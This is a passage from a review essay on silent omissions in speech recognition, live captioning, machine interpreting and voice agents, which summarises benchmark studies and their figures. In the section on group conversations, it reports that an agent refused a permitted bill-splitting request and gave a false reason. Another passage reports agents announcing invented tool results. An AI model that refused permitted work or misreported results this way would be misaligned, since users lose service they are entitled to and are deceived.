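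A newer method, described in *Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), trains a detector on the recogniser's internal representation of the sound to find speech where the recogniser wrote nothing. The detector found 56% of deletions on average, with a false-alarm rate of 0.77%, but only 24% in recordings with room echo. Peng and colleagues made the training examples by distorting clean recordings and marking the words that disappeared from the transcript, so the detector never learned from words that the recogniser also missed in clean audio. It also cannot detect speech that a filter removed before the audio reached the recogniser.

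Their system uses the result to ask the speaker a question, such as whether they could repeat something. This could suit a voice assistant, though the team tested it with simulated users. A captioning service usually can't ask such questions, because it can't interrupt a politician during a debate.

It is unclear whether any live product of 2025 or 2026 predicts deletions. None of these three papers reports one, and recent work on confidence has mostly scored only the words the recogniser produced. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) compares several trained estimators that work this way, and *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) introduces a new method with the same limit. A provider could have something better that it has not described.

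Having a language model correct the transcript afterwards doesn't solve the problem either. In *agentic-ger* (2026), a language model used the context of a whole English recording to repair technical terms in Whisper transcripts. It reduced wrong words by 6.4% and missing words by 0.4%, although missing words made up 43% of the errors in those terms. Unlike a misspelt drug name, a missing one may leave nothing in the transcript for the model to correct.

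### CAST and the cost of recovering missing words

If a system has time to go back to the audio, it can process rejected sound again. *CAST* (Mishra, Bolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a captioning system that Warner Bros. Discovery put into production in late August 2026. The system works on finished programmes, not live ones, needs about 27 minutes of computing for each hour of audio, and passes its transcript to a human reviewer. A second try is possible because the source is still available and viewers have not yet seen the captions.

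CAST handles quiet speech as follows:

1. A program separates voices from music and sound effects.
2. A speech detector marks what it takes to be speech. CAST then runs the detector again on everything it rejected, with looser settings, up to a total of four levels.
3. If a stretch of 0.3 to 20 seconds fails at every level, Gemini 2.5 Pro decides whether it contains at least one recognisable word, and Silero must find at least a quarter of a second of speech.
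4. Whisper transcribes what passes, and further checks look for repeated text and cut-off endings.

The last step is necessary because Whisper sometimes omits words even when the segment contains the complete sentence. CAST adds a short silence before most segments. If the final word seems to last unusually long, which suggests that Whisper stopped early, CAST adds silence at the end and transcribes the segment again.

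Mishra and colleagues compared CAST with WhisperX, the widely used Whisper-based pipeline it replaced, on three public collections. Each cell below gives the WhisperX figure first, then the CAST figure.

| Recordings | Missing words per 1,000 | Wrong words per 1,000 | Extra words per 1,000 | WER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews with speakers of African American Language | 152.7 → 141.7 | 52.4 → 58.0 | 10.0 → 13.3 | 21.5% → 21.3% |
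| Company earnings calls | 68.0 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 50.6 | 21.7 → 27.8 | 14.0% → 13.5% |
| Podcasts | 69.8 → 58.5 | 45.1 → 47.9 | 15.8 → 22.6 | 13.1% → 12.9% |

CAST recovered 11 or 12 words per 1,000 in each collection, but added 3 to 7 extra words. In the interviews, new wrong and extra words offset about four-fifths of the gain. Most of the missing words stayed missing. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since the reference transcripts are verbatim and include hesitations and repeats that a tidy transcript leaves out.

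On 100 of the company's own programmes, CAST cut missing words from 28.8 to 19.1 per 1,000 and slightly reduced extra words. This result is harder to interpret because the references were production captions, and Mishra and colleagues could not establish how people had edited them. They also did not test CAST with repeated speech detection switched off, so its contribution to the improvement is unknown. The totals also do not show whether CAST recovered whole sentences or scattered short words.

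Some extra words may be worth accepting because an editor can delete a spurious word on sight but has to listen to the audio to recover a missing one. In a blind test on 35 programmes, captioners needed 222 minutes to edit each hour of CAST's output and 254 minutes for WhisperX's. This result fits the argument but does not prove it, because CAST made fewer errors of every kind on the company's programmes. Mishra and colleagues also advise that an uncertain system should lose audio rather than invent words, which seems to conflict with their own point about editors.

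### How caption quality scores treat a missing sentence

Live captions get no such review before viewers read them. Regulators and broadcasters can only score them afterwards, and often use the NER model, in which a trained evaluator compares the captions with the audio and grades every error. Romero-Fresco and Fresno, in *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English*, give the three grades. A minor error does not affect comprehension, a standard error causes confusion or omits information the viewer needs, and a serious error creates a new meaning that is believable but false. The usual formula is

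accuracy = (N − E − R) / N × 100

where N is the number of words in the captions, E is the points lost for editing errors such as omissions, and R is the points lost for recognition errors. A minor error costs 0.25 points, a standard error 0.5 and a serious error 1. The pass mark is 98%.

Weighting errors by meaning makes sense, since a lost "well" matters less than a lost "not", but it can understate the effect of missing sentences. Suppose captions with 1,000 words lack ten whole sentences, and the evaluator grades each omission as a standard error. The captions lose 5 points and score 99.5%. If each missing sentence had ten words, the word error rate would be 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The captions would still pass with forty sentences missing. Evaluators rarely grade a lost sentence as a serious error, however important it was, because leaving it out seldom creates a false statement.

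The model's tolerance for omissions partly reflects how people caption live television. Many captions come from respeakers, who listen to a programme and repeat it clearly to a speech recogniser, shortening what they hear to keep up. In eight British clips from 2018, respeakers left out 39% of the words, while automatic captions from Microsoft and Google were about 7% shorter than the speech. Some omissions are harmless, such as a presenter's description of a pastry that is visible on screen. But about eight in ten of the respeakers' errors in those clips lost relevant information.

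Comparing the length of the captions with the length of the speech is not a reliable check either, because misheard phrases can add words that hide a gap elsewhere. In a 2021 American test, such additions made three of six automatic caption samples longer than what the speakers had said.

Since 2019, Canada has required live captions to score at least 98% on its own version of the NER model. Each broadcaster has to score two programmes a month, and in the reports that Romero-Fresco and Fresno examined, the broadcasters chose the ten-minute samples themselves. A long gap outside the sample would not affect the score. Still, a Canadian trial with 21 hearing, deaf and hard-of-hearing evaluators found that trained people score consistently and that the results agree with viewers' impressions.

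The United States sets no minimum score for captions. *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2014), a rule from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), adopts "non-quantitative quality standards" for live and recorded programmes. The National Association of the Deaf (NAD) explains that complete captions must run from the beginning of a programme to the end, to the fullest extent possible. This mainly covers captions that start late or stop early. A sentence missing from the middle fits better under the separate accuracy requirement, which says that captions must reflect the dialogue as fully as possible but sets no limit on how much can be lost.

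Researchers have tried to build automatic scores that reflect how much an error matters. In 2010 NCAM, a US centre for accessible media, surveyed over 350 caption viewers about 41 examples of errors and used the answers to weight each type. Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues (2024) applied approximate versions of those weights in *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television*, but the scores followed the plain word error rate almost exactly. They also tried ACE, which estimates how important each word is and how far an error changes the meaning. ACE compares captions with the correct text sentence by sentence, so someone must first match the sentences by hand, which is difficult when a whole sentence is missing.

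### What caption viewers can and cannot notice

A viewer who relies entirely on captions has no correct text to compare them with. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues first showed 22 deaf and hard-of-hearing people 20 short television clips without sound. Sixteen clips had the original live captions, with a median word error rate of about 25%, and four had professional captions made afterwards. The participants rated the live captions 3.1 out of 7 and the professional ones 5.3. But they reported errors in every clip, and for two of the four professionally captioned clips, half the participants reported mistakes. They could tell poor captions from good ones overall, but their reports did not reliably show whether a particular clip had errors.

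A second study added sound and included 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers and 17 hearing viewers. Both groups again preferred the professional captions. When asked whether there were too many errors, hearing viewers rated the live captions further below the professional ones than deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers did. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues conclude that people who can follow the audio notice caption errors more easily. Viewers who hear nothing may miss even more errors than this difference suggests, since 34 of the 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers said they watch with sound at least sometimes.

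The comments suggest how viewers can notice a gap. A hearing participant complained of missing sentences, while some deaf viewers described a mismatch between the captions and the programme. One deaf viewer struggled because the captions described past events while the picture showed new scenes, and nothing in the text explained the jump. A viewer may also see a speaker's lips moving while the caption does not change. Viewers can tell from these clues that something is wrong, but not what the person said. The clues are weaker when a narrator speaks off screen or the missing sentence was a side remark.

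Neither study removed known sentences to test whether viewers would notice, so there is no detection rate for silent omissions in captions. The link between measured errors and viewers' ratings was weak to moderate, so a broadcaster cannot use low ratings to find gaps or high ratings to rule them out.

These viewers get no second try during the broadcast. Rewinding usually brings back the same captions, and a corrected version comes too late for someone who needed an evacuation notice when it aired.

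## Simultaneous interpreting by machines and by people

In simultaneous interpreting, a person or a machine translates speech, aloud or in writing, while the speaker is still talking. People who need the translation usually don't understand the original well enough to check the translation against it.

### Speaking before the sentence ends

Languages order words differently, so an interpreter may need a word that the speaker has not said yet. Waiting for it makes the meaning clearer but puts the interpreter further behind. Many machine systems cannot change what they have already produced. Polák, Papi and colleagues (2025) say in *Better Late Than Never* that research now concentrates on systems that cannot revise their output, because text that keeps changing flickers on the screen. Spoken output cannot be revised at all, since the listeners have already heard it.

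He, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SimulS2ST-Omni*, built a system that translates speech into speech between Chinese and English. It takes in a fixed number of seconds of audio, then either speaks or waits for more, and whatever it says is final. To train it, the team gave every word of each example translation a release time, the earliest moment at which the system could say it:

release time of a word = the later of (end of the matching source word, release time of the previous translated word)

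If the first English word matches a late Chinese word, an interpreter has to wait for that word before starting the English phrase. In one test recording, the speaker used a Chinese phrase for "the sage on the stage" that puts the lectern first and the sage last. The system translated the phrase correctly when it took in four seconds of audio at a time. With two seconds at a time, it output "It's called a podium" before the word for "sage" arrived, and then stalled.

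The podium is a commission error, but it also causes an omission, because the listener never hears about the sage. The sentence is complete, and the silence after it could be an ordinary pause. A person who made this mistake could add "or rather, the sage on the stage", but would then fall further behind the speaker.

Longer steps seem to help in general. Five people from the team's own laboratory rated how completely and correctly the system conveyed the source, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the steps were lengthened from two seconds to five, the average rating rose from 4.31 to 4.75 for Chinese to English and from 3.95 to 4.18 for English to Chinese. This evidence is modest because the test used only 15 recordings in each direction.

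Measures of delay can hide omissions. Polák and colleagues define true latency as the average time between the end of a source word and the appearance of its translation. A source word with no translation has no delay to measure, so the average excludes it, much as a transcript's average confidence excludes deleted words. A system that skips a sentence may even score better, because it can start on the next one sooner.

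The "no second try" condition applies more strictly at some events than at others. A listener in a full hall cannot stop the speaker, while a listener in a meeting of three people can ask for a repeat, but only if they suspect an omission. A recording helps only with later uses, such as writing the minutes.

### Five systems and 26 interpreters on the same speeches

Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, compared five commercial systems with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students, all working from English into Chinese. The systems came from Tencent, Microsoft Teams, Youdao, iFlyrec and Doubao, but Ding labels them Systems A to E in the results without identifying them. They and the human interpreters worked from a prepared speech on AI by the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak and an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company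 Anthropic. Ding took two consecutive parts from each recording, making four texts. Every person interpreted all four without preparation materials, and every system processed each text once, in February 2026.

Two experienced interpreters, one of them Ding, divided each text into about 25 segments, each with one key message and its supporting detail. They then marked the errors. A major error distorts or omits the key message, or adds something that changes it. A minor error affects a detail but leaves the key message intact. The score is

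error score = major errors + minor errors / 5

and lower is better. On the second part of the speech, System B made five major errors, of which four distorted the meaning and one was an omission. It also made ten minor errors, so its score was 5 + 10/5 = 7.0. One of the human interpreters made four major errors (two distortions and two omissions) and 16 minor ones, nine of them omissions, and scored 4 + 16/5 = 7.2. The totals are almost equal, but the machine mostly changed content and the person mostly left it out.

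The five-to-one weighting came from an informal poll of ten interpreters. Ding also tried ratios of three to one and ten to one, and tried counting only major errors. With every weighting, System B beat most of the people on the speech and few of them on the interview. With the five-to-one weighting, it beat 22 and 21 of the 26 people on the two parts of the speech, but only 3 and 6 on the interview.

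The table compares outputs with similar scores on one part of each recording.

| Output | Error score | Major meaning errors | Major omissions | Minor omissions, excluding list items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech, best system | 7.0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Speech, average of the eight best people | 6.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| Interview, average of the three best systems | 15.0 | 11.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
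| Interview, average of the four people with the closest scores | 14.6 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 10.5 |

The machines omitted less than the people did, even though recognisers can drop whole passages. On the speech, the eight best people also left out 4.5 list items on average, while System B left out none. When Sunak listed growth, jobs and change as benefits of AI, people often dropped one of the three, while the best systems usually kept them all. The four people in the last row were among the weakest on the interview, but the pattern holds when everyone who interpreted it is included, with people averaging 3.1 major omissions and the five systems averaging 0.8.

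These counts probably understate how much content the machines lost. Raters usually marked only one major error per segment, so a badly wrong segment counts as a distortion even if the original message is gone. For example, Sunak said that a Google quantum computer called Sycamore can solve in 200 seconds a problem that would take the fastest supercomputer 10,000 years. System D's Chinese version was "think about how Google became a towering tree", which left out the quantum computer, the supercomputer and the comparison between them.

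The conditions also suited the machines. Both speakers had standard native accents, and the audio went straight into each system without passing through a noisy room. Even so, four of System B's five major errors on the speech came from recognition errors carried into the translation. Ding did not measure delay and scored only the final text on the screen, although the systems may rewrite their text during a speech. A live reader may therefore have had a worse experience than the scores indicate. One speech and one interview are also too few to tell whether the machines performed poorly on unscripted talk in general or because of something else about the interview, such as its faster pace or its two speakers.

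### Strategic omission and what it excuses

Interpreters sometimes leave things out on purpose. *Automatic Estimation of Simultaneous Interpreter Performance* (2018) lists omission among their economising strategies, along with generalising and rephrasing. An interpreter who tries to include the third item of a list may miss the start of the next sentence. Strategic omission means leaving out such details to protect the main message. If the main message is lost, the omission is a loss of information, whatever the reason for it.

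Ding argues that the stronger interpreters omitted material strategically. On the second part of the speech, the eight best interpreters left out an average of 1.5 key messages and 10.4 details, including list items. The eight weakest left out 9.0 key messages, about a third of the total, and 19.3 details. On the first part of the interview, the best eight left out 1.3 key messages and the weakest eight left out 5.0.

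Part of this contrast comes from the scoring method. Ding ranked people by a score in which a lost key message counts five times as much as a lost detail, so anyone who lost many key messages was bound to rank near the bottom. An earlier experiment that Ding cites is better evidence. Professional interpreters outperformed students even though their general working memory was no greater, and the researchers attributed this partly to skill at selecting the more important ideas.

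The scores also don't measure intent. Raters judged what reached the listener, so a list item that the interpreter never heard gets the same mark as one they chose to drop. Many human omissions were minor, but even the best eight lost at least one key message on average in each of these two texts.

Suppose, though, that an interpreter deliberately drops "jobs" from Sunak's list. A rater would mark this as a minor error because the point about benefits survives. But a trade union delegate who came to hear about jobs may wrongly conclude, and report, that Sunak did not mention them, even though the interpreter said nothing false.

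This weakens Ding's distinction between the two kinds of error. Ding writes that an omission leaves the listener with less information, while a distortion can leave them with wrong information and no sign that it is wrong. But an omission also gives no sign that anything is missing, and a listener who assumes the translation is complete can draw a wrong conclusion from it. Some distortions may be easier to notice. When Amodei said that a "march" had been constant, four of the five systems translated the word as the month of March, which a Chinese listener might well find odd. Ding acknowledges not testing any of this with listeners.

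It is also unclear whether listeners would agree to the trade. *What do the metrics mean?* (Downie and Moorkens, 2026) reviews surveys of people who use interpreters. In one, everyone at a philosophy conference ranked fidelity to the speaker's meaning first, but no two of them agreed on what that meant. In another, people wanted a neutral conduit when asked about interpreting in general, but when asked about the event they were attending, they wanted the interpreter to explain terms and clear up misunderstandings. Neither result shows whether listeners would accept unannounced cuts.

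Interpreters have a good strategic reason to drop a detail instead of a key message, but the omission is still silent. They could often disclose it in about a second, for example by adding "among other things" after two items of a list. Ding's counts do not show how often the interpreters did this.

Machines may soon make more of these cuts too. *Redefining Machine Simultaneous Interpretation* (2026) uses language models to give translation systems human-like strategies, including omission and partial summarising, though so far the input is text, not speech. If commercial systems adopt these strategies, Ding's low omission counts may no longer hold, and the software will have to select the details that matter to listeners without any information about them.

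### How automatic scores treat condensation

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers usually score translations automatically. The best-known measure, BLEU, counts how many short runs of words in the output also occur in a reference translation. It also has a brevity penalty, which multiplies the score by

e^(1 − r/c)

when the output, with c words, is shorter than the reference, with r words. If the reference has 20 words and an interpreter conveys the same meaning in 12, the penalty alone cuts the score to about 51% of what it would otherwise be.

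Newer measures use neural networks trained on human ratings, but they can also score the longer version higher. *EviSI* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one system condensed a repeated warning without losing its message and another gave a more elaborate version. Human raters preferred the first, while two versions of COMET, a widely used neural measure, scored the second higher. Ding describes a similar problem in an earlier comparison of machines and professionals. The machines appeared to cover more of the source, but the measure could count a professional's compression as omission.

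*An Automatic Quality Metric for Evaluating Simultaneous Interpretation* (2024) reports that its own measure can miss a critical omission when the amount of output looks about right for the source. Like the word error rate, the measure gives all words equal weight. An automatic score can therefore be low for a good summary and acceptable for a translation that omits a crucial word.

EviSI, which a team mainly from Huawei developed, checks the output against a list of what the speaker said:

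1. A language model reads the full source text, with a reference translation to help it, before it sees any system's output. It lists the key facts, such as names, quantities and dates, and the statements with their participants and conditions. Each item gets an importance from 1 to 3.
2. The model matches each output to the source and checks whether every item came through. It accepts paraphrases and clear pronouns.
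3. It looks separately for errors in logic and fluency, and merges reports of the same error.
4. Ordinary code subtracts the penalties from 100.

For the listed items, the penalty is

penalty = base × importance × loss

The base is 4 for a fact and 5 for a statement. The loss is 0.5 if the item came through only in part, 0.8 if it is missing and 1 if the output contradicts it. Suppose a speaker says a factory will close in March, and the date has an importance of 3. The penalty is 4 × 3 × 0.8 = 9.6 points for leaving out the date and 12 points for giving the wrong month.

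The penalty for an omission is thus 80% of the penalty for a contradiction. Ding's score deducts the same amount for a major omission as for a major distortion. Under the NER model for captions, an evaluator would typically deduct half as much for a missing sentence as for a believable falsehood. Neither Ding nor Yan and colleagues tested their weights against what listeners misunderstood or did.

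Yan and colleagues compared EviSI with professional interpreters' ratings of six commercial systems, using over 2,000 outputs from nine sets of recordings. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means the same ranking of the systems, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse ranking. From English to Chinese, EviSI averaged 0.71 and the best older measure averaged 0.41. From Chinese to English, the figures were 0.47 and 0.33. On one Chinese set, however, EviSI scored −0.07 while a version of COMET scored 0.73.

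For individual outputs, EviSI was not clearly better than the best older measure in either direction. It may therefore help a buyer choose between products, but it is weak evidence about whether a particular speech lost something important. The study did not remove known items to test whether EviSI would detect the omissions. If the language model leaves a fact off its list in the first step, outputs that omit the fact lose no points under that heading. EviSI also needs the complete source text, so it cannot flag omissions during the speech.

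Downie and Moorkens object more broadly that automatic measures compare the output with the source and ignore what the interpreting is for. This objection also applies to EviSI, which assigns importance once for each source text, so "jobs" has the same weight for the union delegate as for everyone else in the hall.

### When a recogniser finds words missing from translated speech

Researchers often evaluate spoken translations by running a speech recogniser on them and scoring the transcript. A study by He and colleagues did this with two different recognisers on the same audio. On one of the four tests, switching to the second recogniser raised a competing system's score from 26.3 to 28.0, while the score of their own system barely changed.

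*Text Grouping Changes Completion-Time Comparisons in Long-Form Simultaneous Speech Translation* (Truong and Le, 2026) shows that a count of missing words can mislead. Truong and Le saved the German text that a translation system produced from ten English talks, and had a speech synthesiser read the same text aloud in two ways. In one version, the synthesiser received each new piece of text, typically about three words, immediately. In the other, it received the pieces in groups collected over up to four seconds. They then transcribed the audio with the recogniser Whisper and compared the transcripts with the 14,336 intended words.

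| Whisper's transcript | Text sent at once | Text grouped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong words | 765 | 446 |
| Extra words | 1,954 | 360 |
| Missing words | 612 | 1,313 |
| All errors | 3,331 | 2,119 |

Grouping cut the total by more than a third, so the speech improved by the usual measure, but the number of missing words more than doubled. The synthesiser, XTTS-v2, may have skipped words when it had longer text to read, or read them so quickly that Whisper missed them, although a listener would have understood. Whisper may also have dropped words that were clear.

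A second recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, also found more missing words after grouping, 1,186 compared with 738. That makes a quirk of Whisper a less likely explanation, but both recognisers could have trouble with the same fast speech. However, in 20 pairs of short clips from the same translation system, both recognisers found slightly fewer missing words after grouping. With Piper, a different synthesiser, Whisper's count for the full talks rose only slightly, from 163 to 168.

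The length of the audio also doesn't show whether words were omitted. Grouping made the XTTS-v2 recordings about a third shorter, and roughly 40% of that reduction was silence. The rest could be faster speech, fewer repetitions or omitted words. Comparing the length of translations has the same problem. A second translation system produced 37% more German words from the same ten talks, but we can't tell whether the first system left things out or the second repeated itself without checking the translations against the English.

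Truong and Le therefore call the missing words recognition mismatches rather than verified omissions. No one listened to the audio for the study. A German speaker could check it at the places where both recognisers' transcripts lack a word. If the words really are absent, they were lost after the translation was finished, and a score based on the translated text, like Ding's, would not count the loss.

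## Voice assistants that do not answer or drop part of a request

Someone talking to a voice assistant can usually interrupt and ask again, which a conference listener cannot do. This makes an omission easier to repair, provided the person notices it before the assistant acts on the incomplete request. Many newer assistants are full-duplex voice agents, which listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes one that handles the conversation itself and passes harder reasoning and actions to other models and tools.

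### How an agent decides whose turn it is

People rarely announce that they have finished speaking, so the agent has to infer it. A common design works like this:

1. While the caller talks, a voice activity detector monitors the audio.
2. Once the speech has stopped for long enough, the agent treats the turn as finished. It then replies or calls a tool, such as a flight search.
3. If the detector picks up speech during the reply, the agent stops talking, and the app discards any audio it has not yet played.

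If the speech detector misses a quiet "yes", the agent keeps waiting and the caller gets no reply. If the agent treats a pause as the end of the caller's turn, it may act on only part of a request. If it treats a cough as an interruption, the caller does not hear the rest of the answer.

An assistant that waits longer interrupts callers less often when they pause, but it replies more slowly. *D2* (2026) describes a full-duplex model that decides at fixed intervals whether to speak. With a decision every 80 milliseconds, it replied after 0.5 seconds on average but stayed quiet through only 21% of the pauses within a caller's sentence. With a decision every 1,040 milliseconds, it stayed quiet through 62% of them, but the average reply took 1.4 seconds.

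### A fast agent that sometimes worked in silence

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how voice agents handle natural speech when they also have to use tools. Twelve people recorded 100 requests with hesitations, pauses and changes of mind, mostly on built-in microphones. Each request required one or more tool calls, such as finding a flight and then booking a ticket. The simulated tools returned fixed answers. An agent completed a task only if it made exactly the expected calls with the right details.

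| System | Tasks completed | Scenarios with a reply | Average time to the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 96% | 6.9 s |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 78% | 4.3 s |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 92% | 7.3 s |
| Step-by-step pipeline | 45% | 100% | 10.1 s |
| Grok | 43% | 94% | 6.7 s |
| Ultravox | 41% | 96% | 8.4 s |

Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest and came second on completed tasks, but it never spoke in 22 scenarios. It still called tools in 19 of them, and in three it made every call correctly. It answered all the easy requests but was silent on 47% of the hard ones. GPT-Realtime was silent in four scenarios and called no tools in any of them.

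When a voice agent doesn't reply, the caller can't tell whether it has finished the work or never started. The caller would naturally ask again, but if the agent has already made a booking, repeating the request may buy a second ticket. The test can't show what would happen after a repeated request, because each recording ends with 30 seconds of room noise and no follow-up from the caller.

The pipeline uses older components in sequence. Whisper turns the speech into text, GPT-4o determines what to do, and a synthesiser reads out the reply. Every transcript leads to a reply, so the pipeline always answered, but it took about 10 seconds.

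Lin and colleagues suggest that Gemini's speed contributed to its silences. The two extremes in the table fit a trade-off between speed and a guaranteed response, but the four systems in between show no clear pattern. Comparing averages also favors Gemini, because its 4.3 seconds excludes the 22 scenarios where it did not reply, none of them easy, while the pipeline's average covers every scenario. Speed alone did not prevent Gemini from answering. On one hard request with three steps and no hesitations, it got every detail right and answered in 3.9 seconds.

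The harm from acting early is clearer when callers correct themselves. In one recording, the caller asked about Rome on 1 June, then changed this to Milan on 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 started its flight search more than two seconds before the caller finished, and searched for Rome. The pipeline also searched for Rome, because Whisper had finalised the first part of the request before the correction arrived. The pipeline completed only 18% of tasks with a self-correction, the lowest score of the six, compared with 59% for GPT-Realtime. These figures come from only about 20 recordings, but they show that a system can reply every time and still miss part of the request.

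### How many failed calls involve an omission

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested whole telephone calls. In each of 278 tasks, a simulated caller contacted a shop, an airline or a telecoms company, and the agent succeeded only if the company's database ended up in the right state. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. Voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31% to 51% with clean audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions.

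These figures are already out of date. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, lists a best voice score of 67% in April 2026 on its *τ-voice* web page. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-Live-1 had reached 84.7% on the English tasks by late October.

An agent can fail a task without omitting anything, for example by cancelling the wrong order or inventing a product number. Ray and colleagues had two people examine 91 failed calls and label the first critical error in each.

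| First critical error | Failed calls |
| --- | --- |
| Agent reasoned wrongly, took a wrong action or lost track of the conversation | 29 |
| Agent transcribed the caller wrongly | 26 |
| Agent made up information | 12 |
| Agent missed speech or went silent | 5 |
| Agent ran out of time | 5 |
| Simulated caller made the error | 14 |

Only the 5 calls in which the agent missed speech or went silent are clearly omissions. Ray and colleagues also describe agents that finished part of a request and forgot the rest, but they count these only among the 29 reasoning errors. The 26 transcription errors are mostly a different problem, typically a name or email address that the agent got wrong even when the caller spelled it out. So probably between 5 and 34 of the 91 failures began with a dropped or unheard detail. The share among all failures could differ, because Ray and colleagues chose tasks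 that text models could do but most voice agents failed, or that most voice agents failed only with realistic audio.

Unanswered turns were more common than these labels suggest. Google's agent replied to 96% of the caller's turns in clean audio and 81% in realistic audio. Ray and colleagues write that it missed nearly a third, but that figure comes from a score that also measures how often the agent stopped talking when interrupted. Many unanswered turns do no lasting harm because the caller repeats the question.

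One call shows how an unanswered turn can become a silent omission. The caller wanted to swap a 1,000-piece jigsaw for an easier one and to correct an address. The agent offered a 500-piece puzzle, and the caller said, "Yes, please." The agent said nothing for five seconds, so the caller moved on to the address, and the agent never returned to the jigsaw. When it later asked if there was anything else, the caller said no and thanked it. A person might have noticed the silence after "Yes, please", but by the end of the call nothing indicated that the jigsaw swap had not been made.

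A test can miss omissions if it rewards an agent for staying quiet. *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) scored 3,825 conversations with five commercial agents. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic was the best at ignoring coughs, asides and other distractions but completed only about 1% of the tasks. In customer-service calls, it made fewer tool calls than the task needed in 58% to 95% of conversations, depending on the industry. The other four agents more often made too many calls than too few, and still failed more than half of their tasks. This suggests doing too little was not their main problem, although an agent that makes too many calls can still leave out a necessary one.

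Dropping silent sessions from the results would also hide omissions. *DuplexLedger* (2026), a test of how voice agents remember and update details, keeps unanswered questions in the record and reports how many cases each score covers.

### Requests added midway and answers cut short

Joi-Bench-Task, published in November 2026, tests newer agents on longer jobs. A simulated user makes five requests at once, such as several checks before a journey, and the tools take 5 to 60 seconds to return results. In some conversations the user adds a sixth request while the tools are running. Each agent has 20 conversations in each condition.

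Realtime 1.5, Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live reported the added result every time, but they reported all six results in only 75%, 50% and 50% of conversations. Across the five agents, the share of conversations in which the agent reported every result fell from 80% without changes to 59% with an added request. Having six results to report instead of five explains little of this drop. If each result had the same independent chance of being left out, the share would fall only to about 77%.

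A user who has just added a request will probably listen for the answer to it and may not notice that an earlier answer is missing. He and colleagues also found that Grok and Gemini sometimes announced invented results before the tools had finished. These are commission errors, but they may hide an omission, because the user hears an invented result instead of the real one.

In another part of the test, the agent had to read out a report with five items. The user interrupted partway through to request a pause or ask a question. Every agent had instructions to resume afterwards. An item counted as omitted if the agent did not read it out in full either before the interruption or after resuming.

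| Agent | Resumed after a pause | Items omitted after a pause | Resumed after a question | Items omitted after a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Live 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 90% | 7% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 95% | 6% | 55% | 40% |
| Realtime 1.5 | 80% | 8% | 30% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 90% | 43% | 70% | 66% |
| Realtime 2 | 5% | 78% | 0% | 80% |

Every agent answered the user's question, but most then failed to finish the report in many conversations. Because the reply is relevant, the user may assume that the report had already ended. A user who knows there are five items can ask for the rest, but users don't know how many items to expect when they ask about problems with a flight.

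Gemini usually resumed after a pause but still omitted 43% of the items. He and colleagues suggest this may happen because an agent can send audio faster than the app plays it. When the user interrupts during the third of five items, the agent may have already sent all five. The app discards the unplayed audio, but if the agent's record shows all five as delivered, the agent will resume at the end of the report. The agent therefore needs a record of what the app has played, as well as what was sent. The study did not test this explanation separately for each agent. GPT Live ran through a different audio interface from the other four, so its lead may partly reflect the test setup.

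A caller who says "mm-hmm" to encourage a voice agent may accidentally cut off its answer. In the τ-Voice tests with realistic audio, OpenAI's agent kept talking through only 2% of these sounds, compared with 85% for Google's and 93% for xAI's.

Agents that serve a group have even more requests to track. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents in conversations with two to seven simulated people. A session succeeded only if the agent handled everyone's request correctly and respected their privacy. The best success rates were 62% without tools and 65% with them. Among agents that could use tools, success rates were 20% to 29% lower in relative terms in groups of four to seven than in groups of two or three.

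Some of these failures, too, are refusals rather than omissions. In a simulated restaurant, one of five diners asked to pay only for their own dishes. Gemini 3.8 Live had permission to arrange this but refused and gave a false reason. The diner therefore knew that the agent had not done it.

As with Nova 2 Sonic, a model that does little can appear to behave well. Freeze-Omni, an open-weight model, failed every *μ-Bench* session and scored zero for keeping track of people's requests. It still scored 76% on a measure of permissions, privacy and fairness, because an agent that loses the earlier conversation cannot reveal what someone said in it.

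Better hearing would solve only part of the problem. *μ-Bench* removed overlapping speech, identified each speaker and supplied a structured version of each request to MiniCPM-o 4.5, the strongest open-weight model in the test. With this help, the model succeeded in 31% of sessions, up from 19%.

### Searching without a condition the user gave

Suppose someone asks for a cheap Italian restaurant in the north of a city, but the assistant leaves out the price and searches only for Italian restaurants in the north. The reply may name a real restaurant with the right food in the right area, so the user might not notice the omission until they get the bill.

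Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, investigated why this happens in text conversations with open-weight language models. Text removes speech recognition as a cause, and open weights let researchers examine a model's internal activity. They ran two checks on each dropped condition:

1. Just before the model wrote its search, a simple classifier read the model's internal activity and estimated whether the type of condition, such as price, was active.
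2. Dokme and Heck then supplied the name of the condition and measured whether the model gave the right value, such as "cheap", a higher probability than any competing value.

An inactive condition counted as weakly represented, which roughly means forgotten. If the condition was active but a wrong value scored higher, the model had confused the values. If it passed both checks but was still missing from the search, the model had retained it without using it. Qwen-7B, a small model, dropped 687 conditions in these tests.

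| Result of the checks | Dropped conditions | Restored after a prompt with the condition's name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgotten | 230 | 48% |
| Confused | 38 | 13% |
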